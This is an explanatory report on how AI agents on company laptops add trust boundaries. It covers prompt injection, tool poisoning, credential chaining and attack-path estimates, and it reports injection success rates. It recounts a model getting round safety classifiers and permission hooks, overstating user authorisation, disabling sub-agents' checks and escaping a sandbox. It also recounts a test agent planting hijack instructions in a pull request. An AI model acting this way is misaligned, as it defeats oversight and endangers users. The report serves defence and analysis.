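# How AI agents on endpoints multiply trust boundaries and let a compromised device reach core infrastructure

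## What are endpoints, AI agents and trust boundaries?

An endpoint is a device at the edge of an organisation's network on which people or programs work, such as a salesperson's laptop or an engineer's workstation. Attackers have long targeted endpoints because people open attachments and follow links on them. Companies now also run AI agents on endpoints. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A coding agent asked to fix a bug searches the project for the cause, edits the files and runs the tests. It needs much of its user's access to do this, so anyone who gains influence over the agent also gains some of that access. The risk for a company is that an attacker could use this access to get from one laptop to the systems everybody else depends on.

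In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six government cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom distinguish AI agents from generative AI. Generative AI produces text, images or audio, usually for a person to use. An agentic system connects a generative model to tools, outside data, memory and a planning routine so that it can act without a person intervening. Some agentic systems also start other agents to handle parts of a job. The tools often come from a tool server, a program that offers an agent actions such as reading files or querying a database. Many tool servers use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

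### How common they are

Good figures for the share of company devices that run an agent are hard to find. The closest available from organisations that don't sell security products are surveys of software developers. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its survey also counted cloud agents together with agents on developers' own machines, so the 90% is not the share of machines that run an agent.

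Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a lower figure for April 2026, when 37% of respondents used agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. The sample was smaller, with 1,100 developers and technology professionals in 177 countries, according to *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026). It included students and academic researchers, but even among developers alone, only 40% used agents daily, so the mix of respondents doesn't explain much of the gap. A few months of fast adoption and a different way of finding respondents might explain more of it.

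Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026) uses data from machines instead of a survey. It puts the share of developers using AI coding assistants at 49.5% in December 2025, 60.5% in May 2026 and 55.5% in June. The figures cover only Cyberhaven's customers, Cyberhaven sells data-security software, and "coding assistants" is probably a wider category than agents in the strict sense. None of the three sources gives a figure for all company laptops, and developers are a minority in most companies.

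### What is different about an agent on a laptop

Suppose a developer asks a plain chatbot in a browser tab why a program crashes. The developer pastes in the error message, reads the suggestion and decides whether to try it. The browser blocks the chatbot's page from accessing the developer's files, so the suggestion changes nothing on the laptop unless the developer applies it.

Given the same question, an agent on the same laptop opens the project's files, searches the web for the error message, reads a forum thread, downloads a software package that somebody in the thread recommended, and runs it. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the company's rollout of two such tools, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. It describes the agents as executing "semi-autonomous commands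 on behalf of the user".

An AI agent acting on behalf of a user usually runs under that user's own account, so the operating system gives both the same permissions. The agent can open anything the user can, including saved keys and passwords.

None of that is unique to AI. A text editor also runs under the user's account and could in principle delete everything the user owns. An editor is fairly safe because its programmers decided in advance what it does. If someone opens a malicious document in it, the editor only displays the text, unless the editor has a bug. An agent chooses its next step at run time based on what it has just read, and strangers wrote much of that material, which includes web pages, emails, bug reports and comments in other people's code. A web browser also handles material from strangers, but browser makers have spent many years isolating web pages from the rest of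 the machine. People install an agent largely because it can act across that separation. How much it can reach depends on the settings. Some agents run in a restricted environment or ask before running a risky command, and these are more like the chatbot.

### Credentials and permissions

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is making a request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes authentication, which verifies who is making a request, from authorisation, which grants that party access to something. A token usually works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies a mail token from a laptop can read the mail from another country without learning the password. The six agencies add that tokens are easiest to steal when an organisation never changes them, shares one among several agents or stores them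 carelessly.

Agents often get their tokens through delegated access, in which a user lets a program act on their account at another service. The common standard for this is OAuth. The user signs in at the service and approves a list of permissions, and the service then issues the program a token that carries only those permissions. The program never handles the password. Anyone who has clicked "Allow" so that an assistant could read a work calendar has done this. The weak point is the list of permissions, which can be broader than the program needs. One of the agencies' examples is a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking.

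Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005). An agent that summarises documents, for example, gets permission to read them but not to delete them. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was to limit damage from accidents and errors, which matters for agents because a good deal of what goes wrong with them involves no attacker.

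An agent that holds more permissions than its task needs is over-entitled. In the agencies' example, a company gives an agent write access to the whole file system so that it can install security patches on endpoints. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch on all endpoints and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and it can delete the logs only because it has more access than patching requires.

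### Trust boundaries and confused deputies

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests need checking because they pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The login page of a company's payroll site is one, because anyone on the internet can type into it but only some people should get in. Engineers draw trust boundaries as dotted lines on a diagram of the system. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* lists firewalls, connections to third-party services and administrator-only areas as typical places to draw one.

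A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. When a company connects an agent to a shared mailbox, for instance, anyone who can email that address can put text in front of the agent. The agencies say that every component of an agentic system widens the attack surface, whether it is a tool, an outside data source or the agent's memory.

This widening matters because of prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the agencies' example, an agent that monitors an inbox reads such text in a phishing email and downloads malware. The user's request and the attacker's email reach the model as one run of text, so the model has to infer which parts carry authority, and it can infer wrongly.

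Security engineers encountered a similar problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

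Hardy looked for a faulty line of code and found none. The compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave it the extra licence. A check for the billing file's name would have protected that file but not the other sensitive files beside it. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer and its own licence, and could not show which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program in that position, with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks it into using on that party's behalf.

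Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The customer would have had to hand over a capability for the output file, and no customer had one for the billing records.

An agent that obeys an injected instruction is also a confused deputy. Hardy's customer controlled only a file name, and the compiler's programmers had fixed everything else, but a stranger whose text reaches an agent can try to supply the whole task.

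### A company with 1,000 laptops

Core infrastructure means the systems on which the rest of an organisation depends: identity, source code, build and release, cloud administration and device management. For example, nobody can work when the service that checks every employee's login is down, and an intruder who controls that service can log in as anyone.

An invented company makes the distance from a laptop to such systems easier to see. It has 1,000 laptops, and each runs one agent under its user's account. The users can reach a source-code repository, the store that holds the company's programs and the history of changes to them. The repository feeds a build system, which turns code into finished software. The build system in turn holds a role in the company's cloud account. A role is a named bundle of permissions that a program can take on, and this one lets the build system put new software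 on the company's servers. The layout is a single line:

laptop and agent → repository → build system → cloud account

No laptop here connects to the cloud account. There is a trust boundary at each arrow, but ordinary work crosses all of them every day, because the system exists to carry code from a developer's laptop to a running server. An intruder might not have to break anything along the way if a harmful change can take the same route as a normal one. Real companies differ in ways that greatly affect this risk, such as whether a given user can change code or only read it, and whether a second person has to approve each change. The example also simplifies by putting one agent on every laptop, which fits a software firm better than a hospital.

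The blast radius of a component is everything that somebody could read, change or destroy once that component is compromised. If a laptop's user can read the whole repository but not change it, the laptop's blast radius includes all of the company's source code, but that access alone doesn't extend it to the cloud account. If a developer once left a cloud key in the code, however, an intruder could use the laptop's credential to get into the repository, find the key and use it to enter the cloud account. Using one credential to obtain another in this way is called credential chaining.

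A cascade is a failure or compromise in one component that causes others in the components that trust or depend on it. A faulty change that passes through the build system and crashes every server that installs it is a cascade, even though nobody attacked anything. Cascades can also spread between agents. The agencies give the example of one agent that fully trusts another, so a compromise of the second affects the first.

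Core infrastructure also includes the management plane, the central systems that set policy for many devices or agents and can send them commands and updates. One example is a device-management service that lets one administrator install a program on all 1,000 laptops in an afternoon.

Each agent adds trust boundaries to the laptop it runs on, and the company has 1,000 laptops. "Trust-boundary multiplication" is a label for that pattern. It isn't an established theorem or something anyone can measure directly, partly because engineers have no agreed unit to count. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?* describes how loosely the term developed. A standard Microsoft textbook on secure programming didn't mention trust boundaries in its first edition in 2002 but defined them in its second a year later. Microsoft has since adopted the term "security boundary", which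 in practice means a trust boundary that the company has defended robustly over a long period. Under that usage, what counts as a boundary depends partly on a company's commitment to defending it.

Related terms aren't firmly defined either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses "cross-layer cascade" as its own working term for a failure that starts in one layer of an AI system and spreads to others, for example from a compromised build to a data breach. More trust boundaries wouldn't necessarily mean more danger. A firewall is a trust boundary added on purpose, and it helps because it checks what comes through.

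## Which trust boundaries does an agent add to a device?

An engineer at the invented company asks the agent on one of the 1,000 laptops to fix a bug that a customer described on a public issue tracker, a website where anyone can report software faults. The agent reads the report, searches the project's files, looks something up through a tool server, edits the code and runs the tests. The job might take ten minutes, and it relies on at least eight trust boundaries. Most of them either didn't exist on the laptop or mattered much less before the agent was installed.

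### What goes into the model

The bug report is outside content that anyone with an account on the tracker could have written, and the model that reads it acts on the engineer's behalf. The operating system doesn't check what the report says, because it handles the report as text arriving over an ordinary network connection. Any check on the content has to come from the model or the agent. Developers train models to treat retrieved text as information, not orders, and some agents also filter for planted instructions. Both checks depend on judging what the text means, so a cleverly worded instruction can get past them.

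An AI agent can also write instructions meant to hijack another agent. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model sent real software developers a malicious pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The agent hid instructions in the pull request that were designed to hijack any AI coding assistant that reviewed the change.

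Many coding agents also read an instruction file from the project's folder when they start. A model usually gives this file more weight than a web page, because users write their own standing instructions there. But the engineer's colleagues can also change the file, and so can outside contributors if the company accepts their code. The operating system checks which account writes to the file, and when the engineer downloads the latest version of the project, that account is the engineer's own. Some agents ask the user whether to trust a folder before acting on its contents, but *Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) lists incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which settings files inside a repository bypassed this prompt.

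Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, usually called "memory". Something the agent reads on Monday can enter its notes and affect a different job on Friday. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, describes this route: hostile content comes in through a tool, stays in memory and later leads to an unauthorised action. The paper also looks closely at 22 studies that attacked agents and published their materials. Most of that evidence concerns attacks on a single agent's prompts, memory or tools, and less of it covers attacks over a long period, so it's hard to say how often a planted note would survive weeks of ordinary use.

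### What the model can set off

A model only produces text. The agent program around it turns some of that text into file changes and commands for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The operating system checks that the engineer's account has permission for whatever the command does. The agent may add its own check by asking the engineer to approve the command, comparing it with a list of safe ones, or running it in a sandbox, which limits what it can reach.

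An engineer who has already approved many harmless commands probably reads the next one less carefully. A list of safe commands probably includes the one that runs the project's tests, and allowing that command allows any code that somebody has put in a test file. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan adds that agents start other programs whose behaviour the agents' own safeguards don't monitor. Content that subverts an agent can also subvert any safeguard that runs inside it.

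A model can also get around a check when there's no attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports rare cases from the company's monitoring of its internal use. Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks (small programs that run before an action and can refuse it), sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched further agents with their permission checks disabled. All this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean dozens of cases per million. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

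### How an agent trusts its tool servers

The engineer's agent uses a tool server to search the company's documentation. Many tool servers run on the laptop, where the agent starts them as ordinary programs with the permissions of the engineer's account. The MCP standard defines the messages that agents and servers exchange, but it leaves enforcing limits to whoever builds the agent. In practice, the main check is often the engineer's decision to install the server.

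The server's author therefore has a program running on the laptop and a way to put text in front of the model. Each tool comes with a description of what it does, and *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model reads this description as trusted context. An attacker who writes or alters the description can steer the model, which security researchers call tool poisoning. Yang and colleagues consider this kind of attack to have no analogue in traditional software.

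Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, collected several variants:

- In a "rug pull", a server behaves well until people trust it and then changes. One weather tool replaced its description after the third call with an instruction to read a configuration file and retrieve keys.
- In a "puppet attack", one server's description changes how the agent uses another server. A server that supplied the time told the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers that it made through a separate payment tool.
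- A server's own code can be malicious, with no trick played on the model at all. A mapping server that looked harmless assembled a different web address while running and contacted that address in place of the real map service.

An engineer's approval at installation offers little protection against any of these. The weather tool was harmless when people approved it, and nothing in the mapping server's descriptions looked wrong.

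Bühler and colleagues also used language models to list the capabilities that tool servers require, based on each server's code and documentation. They studied the 296 most popular servers they could download from a public directory. Of these, 83.1% needed to connect to the network, 79.6% to read environment variables, 74.1% to read files and 49.3% to write them. Environment variables are settings that programs pass to one another, and they often include keys. Two of the researchers wrote their own lists for 48 of the servers, and these matched the generated lists on 96.5% of entries, so the percentages are probably close to correct.

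Stealing a file requires the ability to read it and send it somewhere. The two percentages, 83.1 and 74.1, add up to 157.2, so at least 57% of the servers need both abilities for legitimate reasons. The others aren't necessarily safer. About a quarter of all the servers don't need to read files, but a server that runs under the engineer's account with no further restriction can read them anyway.

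Popular servers may also be better made than obscure ones, and the directory listed about 6,000 servers in September 2025. Bühler and colleagues also cite a separate study in which a conventional scanner found security vulnerabilities in around 7% of 1,899 servers.

### What else the account can reach

A developer's laptop usually holds several credentials, such as a key for logging in to other machines, a token for the source-code repository and a profile for the company's cloud account. The operating system's file permissions protect these from the laptop's other users, but not from the agent, because it runs under the developer's account. A credential broker, which makes requests on the agent's behalf without giving it the credentials, would add a check that most laptops don't have today.

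Tool servers increase the number of credentials in use. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers, 88% of which required credentials. About 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, which stay valid until somebody replaces them, and only 8.5% used OAuth. People also publish these keys by accident. A survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

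Another boundary separates the agent from other programs running under the engineer's account, and it is weak in both directions. Desktop operating systems protect users from each other more than they protect one user's programs from each other, although macOS, for instance, asks before an app uses the camera. A malicious program that the engineer has installed by mistake can therefore read the agent's tokens, edit its instruction file, or start the agent and give it a task. The agent cannot reliably verify that the task came from the engineer. Malware has already used agents installed on victims' machines to search for secrets.

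Some agents also accept requests over a network, so the program sending them doesn't have to be on the laptop. *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites a scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 copies of an agent called OpenClaw exposed on the internet, many running with default settings. Anyone who takes over such an agent gets its access to files, credentials and internal systems. They also get its browser sessions, which can let them into websites where the user is already logged in, without the password.

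### The model provider and the agent's vendor

Most agents send their text to a model on the provider's servers, so the bug report and parts of the company's code leave the laptop. Encryption protects them in transit, and a contract usually governs what the provider may keep. The laptop's firewall can check that the connection goes to the provider's address, but it generally can't read the contents, so an agent that sends too much looks much like one that sends only what it needs. *The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) mentions reports of a coding tool that uploaded users' full codebases. The agent also turns the provider's replies into actions, so an intruder who could alter those replies could direct the agent without planting anything in a document.

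Updates come from the agent's vendor, which may be a different company from the model provider. The usual check is a digital signature or the vendor's account at a software registry. Either one shows that the update came through the vendor's release process but not who controlled that process, so attackers have been able to send out a hijacked agent update. All software that updates itself has this weakness. But with an agent, the model provider can also change the model on its own servers, which changes the laptop's behaviour without any new file for the operating system to check.

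### Why the operating system can't separate the user's request from a stranger's

Suppose the engineer asks the agent to post a log file on the issue tracker so the customer can see it. The agent opens the file, connects to the tracker and posts the contents. On another day, a sentence hidden in a bug report leads the model to post the same file, which now contains a customer's password, and the agent goes through the same three steps.

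An operating system decides whether to allow a call by checking the account the process runs under, the requested operation, and the file or connection involved. These are the same in the two cases. The cases differ in whose words led to the call, and the call doesn't include that information.

The important step came earlier, when the model treated a stranger's sentence as part of its task. The operating system had nothing to block, because this step didn't open a file or start a program. For most agents, the step doesn't happen on the laptop, because the model runs on the provider's servers.

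The operating system could still refuse a call regardless of who asked for it. This works well when no legitimate task needs the call. Bühler and colleagues built a system that limits each tool server to a declared list of permissions, and it prevented a malicious server from reading a login key. It couldn't stop the time server's attack on cryptocurrency transfers, because the attack changed only the payment details and the transfers used a connection that the rules allowed. A rule against posting to the issue tracker would stop the password leak, but it would also block the engineer's own request.

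Darapaneni and colleagues call the rules applied when an agent acts "action control". These rules cover which tools the agent may use and what it may do with them, whereas access control covers what data it may see. Action control can be much finer than a file permission. For example, a rule could let the agent post log files only after a person has looked at them, but somebody has to foresee that situation and write the rule.

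It is also hard to work out afterwards who did what, and why. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan notes that the services an agent uses often can't distinguish its actions from those of its user. *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for heads of security, includes this distinction among the questions to ask about any agent. Labelling the agent's actions would help an investigator a good deal, but the label would show only that the agent posted the file. To find out why, the investigator would still have to go back through everything the model had read.

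### How often planted instructions succeed

If the model is the main check on outside content, its failure rate matters a lot. The best public figures from 2026 mostly concern Anthropic's models. They come from Anthropic's own tests and from tests by Gray Swan, an outside security firm. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April system card, covers a 19-scenario benchmark that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarised the June card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers results for a later model, Opus 5.

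| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Gray Swan, 19 scenarios | 100 | 4.8% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Worst-scoring Gemini model | Gray Swan, 19 scenarios | 100 | 75.6% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, prompt injection | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan, prompt injection | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
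| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, prompt injection | 15 | 2.6% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, prompt injection | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Fable 5 | Coding agent, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |

In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the defence. In a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1, released in September, as its most robust model so far on the outside prompt-injection benchmark.

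Models are quickly getting better at resisting prompt injection. The differences between developers are also large, at least as of April, so a company's risk depends heavily on which model its agents use. It's less clear how well the figures carry over to a real laptop. The browser result comes from Anthropic's own software and includes whatever protections that software adds, so the same model might do worse in another company's agent. The tests also use different scenarios and numbers of attempts, so the 4.8% and the 2.0% aren't directly comparable. Zero successes in 129 scenarios doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

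### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A defence that stops 99% of attempts would therefore have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent, though, partly because a model tends to have particular weak spots. Suppose one scenario in a test of 100 always works for the attacker and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1% after one attempt at each scenario and still 1% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the rate after 100 attempts would be 63%.

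The figures for Mythos Preview look more like the imaginary test than the formula. *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives the success rate of a single attack attempt as 0.1% in one place and 0.6% in another. If attempts were independent, at least one of 100 would succeed about 9.5% of the time at the lower rate and 45% at the higher one. The measured figure was 4.8%, so repetition helped the attackers less than the formula predicts at either rate.

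An attacker who sees how a model responds can change the wording, so the twentieth attempt may be more likely to work than the first. The defender might notice the failed attempts and block the attacker's account before one succeeds. Otherwise, a wording that works will probably keep working until the developer changes the model or the filter.

The probability that a given laptop will suffer a successful attack depends on both these rates and how often its agent reads planted text. An agent that answers email from the public could encounter planted text every day, while one that works only on the company's own code might go months without encountering any.

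### Does an agent only inherit its user's risk?

Some security writers think this way of describing agents exaggerates what's new. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, holds that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Centric Consulting argues similarly in *AI agents aren't creating security problems, they're revealing them*. In many companies, it points out, employees get copies of each other's permissions, keep their old access when they change roles, and share files "temporarily" but never review them. Sensitive information stayed private mainly because it was tedious to find, so an agent that finds it in seconds exposes permissions that were already wrong.

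Much of the inheritance view is true. An agent that has only the engineer's account can't open a file that the account can't open, so removing access the engineer doesn't need makes the agent safer too. Lorica makes the related point that what an agent is allowed to change can matter more than how capable its model is. If the inheritance view is right, a company worried about agents should spend much of its effort on routine work such as removing unneeded access.

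The agent leaves the laptop's permissions unchanged, but it lets more people influence how they are used. Before the agent arrived, a stranger who wrote a bug report could affect the engineer's files only by exploiting a flaw in some program or by persuading the engineer to do something. Now the stranger can also put instructions in the report, which the model may follow when it reads them.

People fall for tricks too, and an employee who opens a phishing attachment is also a kind of confused deputy, which is a fair point in favor of the inheritance view. The best current models may even be harder to fool than a tired employee, and testing people and agents on the same attacks would help settle whether they are. But an agent reads far more untrusted text than a person does, and acts on it at machine speed without someone checking each step. It also often has access that the user didn't have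 before, such as tokens for newly connected services.

The opposite view is that an agent's attack surface grows with the number of sources it reads multiplied by the number of kinds of action it can take. Suppose the engineer's agent reads from four sources (web pages, bug reports, email and project files) and can take five kinds of action. Anything the model reads can influence any action it takes, so there are 4 × 5 = 20 routes from a source to an action. If the engineer then installs a tool server that supplies one new source and one new kind of action, the company has only two more things to check, but the number of routes rises from 20 to 5 × 6 = 30.

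A list of boundaries doesn't show how an attack can move between them. Baek and colleagues write that an attack can enter through one boundary, compromise a different part of the agent and do its damage somewhere else. Memory adds routes over time, because text the agent saved last month can combine with a tool the engineer installs today.

The product is a misleading measure of danger, however. Many of the 30 routes are harmless, such as one that lets a web page get the agent to reformat a comment. The routes also aren't independent. They all pass through the same model, so a model that resists planted instructions better makes all of them safer. Blocking one of the six actions, such as posting to public websites, closes all five routes that lead to it. The growth in routes is a good reason to consider each new tool together with the ones already installed, but risk doesn't necessarily grow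 at the same rate.

The inheritance view is better for estimating the worst case. If the engineer's account can't change the company's repository, an agent following a planted instruction can't use that account to change it, however many routes there are. That limit fails if the agent finds another credential, which a developer's laptop is likely to contain.

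## How does risk grow with the number of agents, and how far can one compromise spread?

An agent adds about eight trust boundaries to a laptop, and the invented company has 1,000 laptops. Multiplying one agent's risk by 1,000 gives a poor estimate of the company's risk because some parts of the risk grow in proportion to the number of devices and others grow much faster. The chance of losing core infrastructure can almost stop growing once a company is large enough.

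### Boundaries, links and paths

The number of trust boundaries grows in proportion to the number of devices. With eight boundaries on each laptop, a company with 1,000 laptops has 8,000. Most of this growth means extra work, because someone has to maintain the checks at every boundary. A company that sets up every laptop the same way can design the checks once and copy them, but it also copies any mistakes.

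The number of possible links between agents grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Each of 1,000 agents could send text to 999 others, which makes 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 possible links, counting each direction separately. With 2,000 agents there would be 3,998,000, about four times as many. These figures are upper limits, and there are no links at all if the agents can't message one another and never read what other agents have written. If 1,000 agents can exchange messages only within teams of ten, each team has 10 × 9 = 90 possible links, and the 100 teams have 9,000 in total.

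The number of attack paths grows with the number of links between systems. An attack path is a series of steps that takes an intruder from a device to a target. Each laptop at the company has one, which runs through the repository and the build system to the cloud account. Suppose the company expands to three repositories, two build systems and two cloud accounts, and connects every repository to both build systems and each build system to both cloud accounts. It has added four systems, but each laptop now has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths. A new laptop adds 12 paths, whereas a new link between two central systems can add paths for all 1,000 laptops.

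### How often would one laptop lead to the core?

The probabilities in this example are invented, and a real company's could be many times higher or lower. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2% chance each month of gaining control of any given laptop, independently of the others. A single laptop would go about 42 years on average before this happened. In a company with 1,000 laptops, the chance that the attacker gains control of none in a given month is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 86%. The average is two laptops a month.

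An attacker who controls a compromised laptop gets a harmful change into the repository with probability 0.5. If that works, the attacker uses the change to take over the build system with probability 0.3, and from there becomes an administrator of the cloud account with probability 0.2. The chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3%.

The chance that an attacker reaches the company's cloud account depends on what determines whether those steps succeed. Success might depend on the particular laptop, for example on what its user can change and how carefully a colleague reviews the change that day. Each compromise then has an independent 3% chance of reaching the cloud account. The monthly probability for one laptop is 0.002 × 0.03 = 0.00006, so the probability that the attacker reaches the account from at least one of the 1,000 laptops is 1 − (1 − 0.00006)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 5.8%, in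 a month and 51% over a year.

The outcome might instead depend on one configuration that all the laptops share. Suppose there is a 3% chance that this configuration has every flaw an attacker needs, such as a repository that accepts changes without a second person's approval and a build system whose cloud role is far too broad. If it does, every attacker who takes a laptop gets through; otherwise none does. The chance of losing the cloud account in a month is then 0.03 × 0.86, or 2.6%. Over a year it is only about 3%, because an attacker will almost certainly take at least one laptop, and further attempts on the same configuration don't add to the risk.

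Both versions average 0.72 successful intrusions per company a year. If each compromise has an independent chance of success, about 51 of 100 companies would suffer at least one intrusion in a year, and most of those would have only one or two. With a shared configuration, only about three of 100 companies would suffer any, but each of those three would have roughly 24, assuming nobody fixed the flaw.

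The number of laptops also matters much more in one version than in the other:

| Laptops | Attacker takes at least one in a month | Attacker reaches the cloud account in a month, fresh chances | Attacker reaches the cloud account in a month, shared configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 5.8% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 45% | 3.0% |

The best remedy also depends on whether each compromise has a fresh chance of spreading or all of them depend on a shared configuration. If the company halves the monthly risk to each laptop, the yearly figure falls from 51% to 30% with fresh chances but stays at about 3% with a shared configuration. Halving the chance of the last step, from the build system to the cloud account, also lowers the first figure to 30%, but it cuts the second to 1.5%. Under a shared configuration, protecting laptops achieves very little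 until somebody fixes the configuration. The 3% also reflects the company's uncertainty about its own settings, which it could resolve by checking them.

Real companies are somewhere between the two versions. Administrators change settings, so a company that is safe one month may not be safe the next. If the shared configuration had a new 3% chance of being flawed each month, the yearly figure would be 27%. The laptops aren't fully independent either, since many agents might read the same poisoned web page, and a fault in central management can affect every device at once.

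### Mapping who can log in where

A company can replace some of this guesswork with an authentication graph, which shows machines as points and possible logins as arrows. An arrow from machine A to machine B means somebody who controls A can find a credential there that works on B. Following several arrows in a row is called credential chaining. The machines an intruder can reach from A this way are a large part of A's blast radius.

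Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, built such a graph for a real Windows network of 3,791 systems and drew an arrow only where the credential gave administrator rights on the other machine. Powell merged machines that belonged to the same user, along with groups of near-identical systems, which left 3,389. The first version covered only local accounts, whose credentials stay on a machine permanently.

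On this network, an attacker who took over one office computer could not have moved freely through the rest using local accounts alone. From a given starting point, the attacker could reach only 2.9 other systems on average. The longest chain had five steps, and 889 systems had no links.

There were exceptions. Local accounts on 1,853 systems could administer the same two machines, so an intruder on any of those systems was one step from both. Powell also identified 56 systems from which an intruder could spread unusually well. Two of these could each reach 80 others. One had direct access to 73 systems, which an administrator looking at that account would probably notice. The other had direct access to only 26 and reached the rest through chains of permissions, none of which looked alarming on its own.

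Powell then calculated what would happen if the company disabled remote logins by local accounts. The average reach fell from 2.9 systems to 1.9, and the longest chain fell from five steps to two. The system that relied on chains could reach three others instead of 80. The one with broad direct access could still reach 67, probably because most of its access came through group membership, which this setting doesn't affect.

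Powell then added people who were logged in. When an administrator logs in to a machine, Windows may keep the credential in memory to save them from retyping it. A week of login records showed these credentials on 362 systems, about a tenth of the network. Many belonged to administrators with very wide access, so the number of arrows rose from 8,747 to 547,334 and the average reach from 2.9 systems to 373. Powell estimated that an attacker who phished a random workstation would have a 4% chance of landing one step away from an administrator of the whole network.

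These figures assume that credential theft always succeeds and goes unnoticed, so they probably overstate what an intruder could do with logins alone. They also leave out software flaws, which could give an intruder other ways in. Powell warned that the numbers describe one particular network.

### The identity snowball

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), an earlier study of a much larger organisation, found far more exposure. It examined what it called identity snowball attacks, a form of credential chaining that uses the accounts of the people logged in to each machine. The data covered 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts over eight and a half days in March 2007.

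Researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those where somebody had logged in. From 981 of them, an attacker could compromise more than 1,000 others. Even under an assumption that favoured the defender, that each login credential disappeared immediately after use, a typical starting machine led to more than 700 others within a day.

One cause was that groups with thousands of members had administrator rights on some machines. Another was that automated scripts logged in to many machines with powerful accounts, which exposed those accounts on every machine. People had usually granted these rights for a sensible local reason, but nobody had the tools to see their combined effect.

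Heat-ray, the researchers' program, searched the graph for permissions whose removal would cut off the most machines. A person accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the program learned from the answers. In ten rounds, which took less than three hours in total, the person accepted 1,745 of 9,000 suggestions. In the resulting graph, only 41 of 1,000 randomly chosen machines had a path to more than 1,000 others.

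Simpler rules did much worse with the same number of suggestions. Restricting powerful accounts to logging in on a single machine still left about 776 of 1,000 starting machines that led to more than 1,000 others. Removing administrator rights from the groups with the widest reach left about 503 such machines, and combining the two rules left about 240. Rules applied to one account or group at a time can miss dangerous combinations.

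Remote Credential Guard, one of the protections Windows has gained since 2007, keeps administrators' credentials off the machines they log in to remotely. Powell calculated that installing it everywhere would cut the average reach from 373 systems to 270. But it would mostly help servers, so the 4% risk from phishing a workstation wouldn't change.

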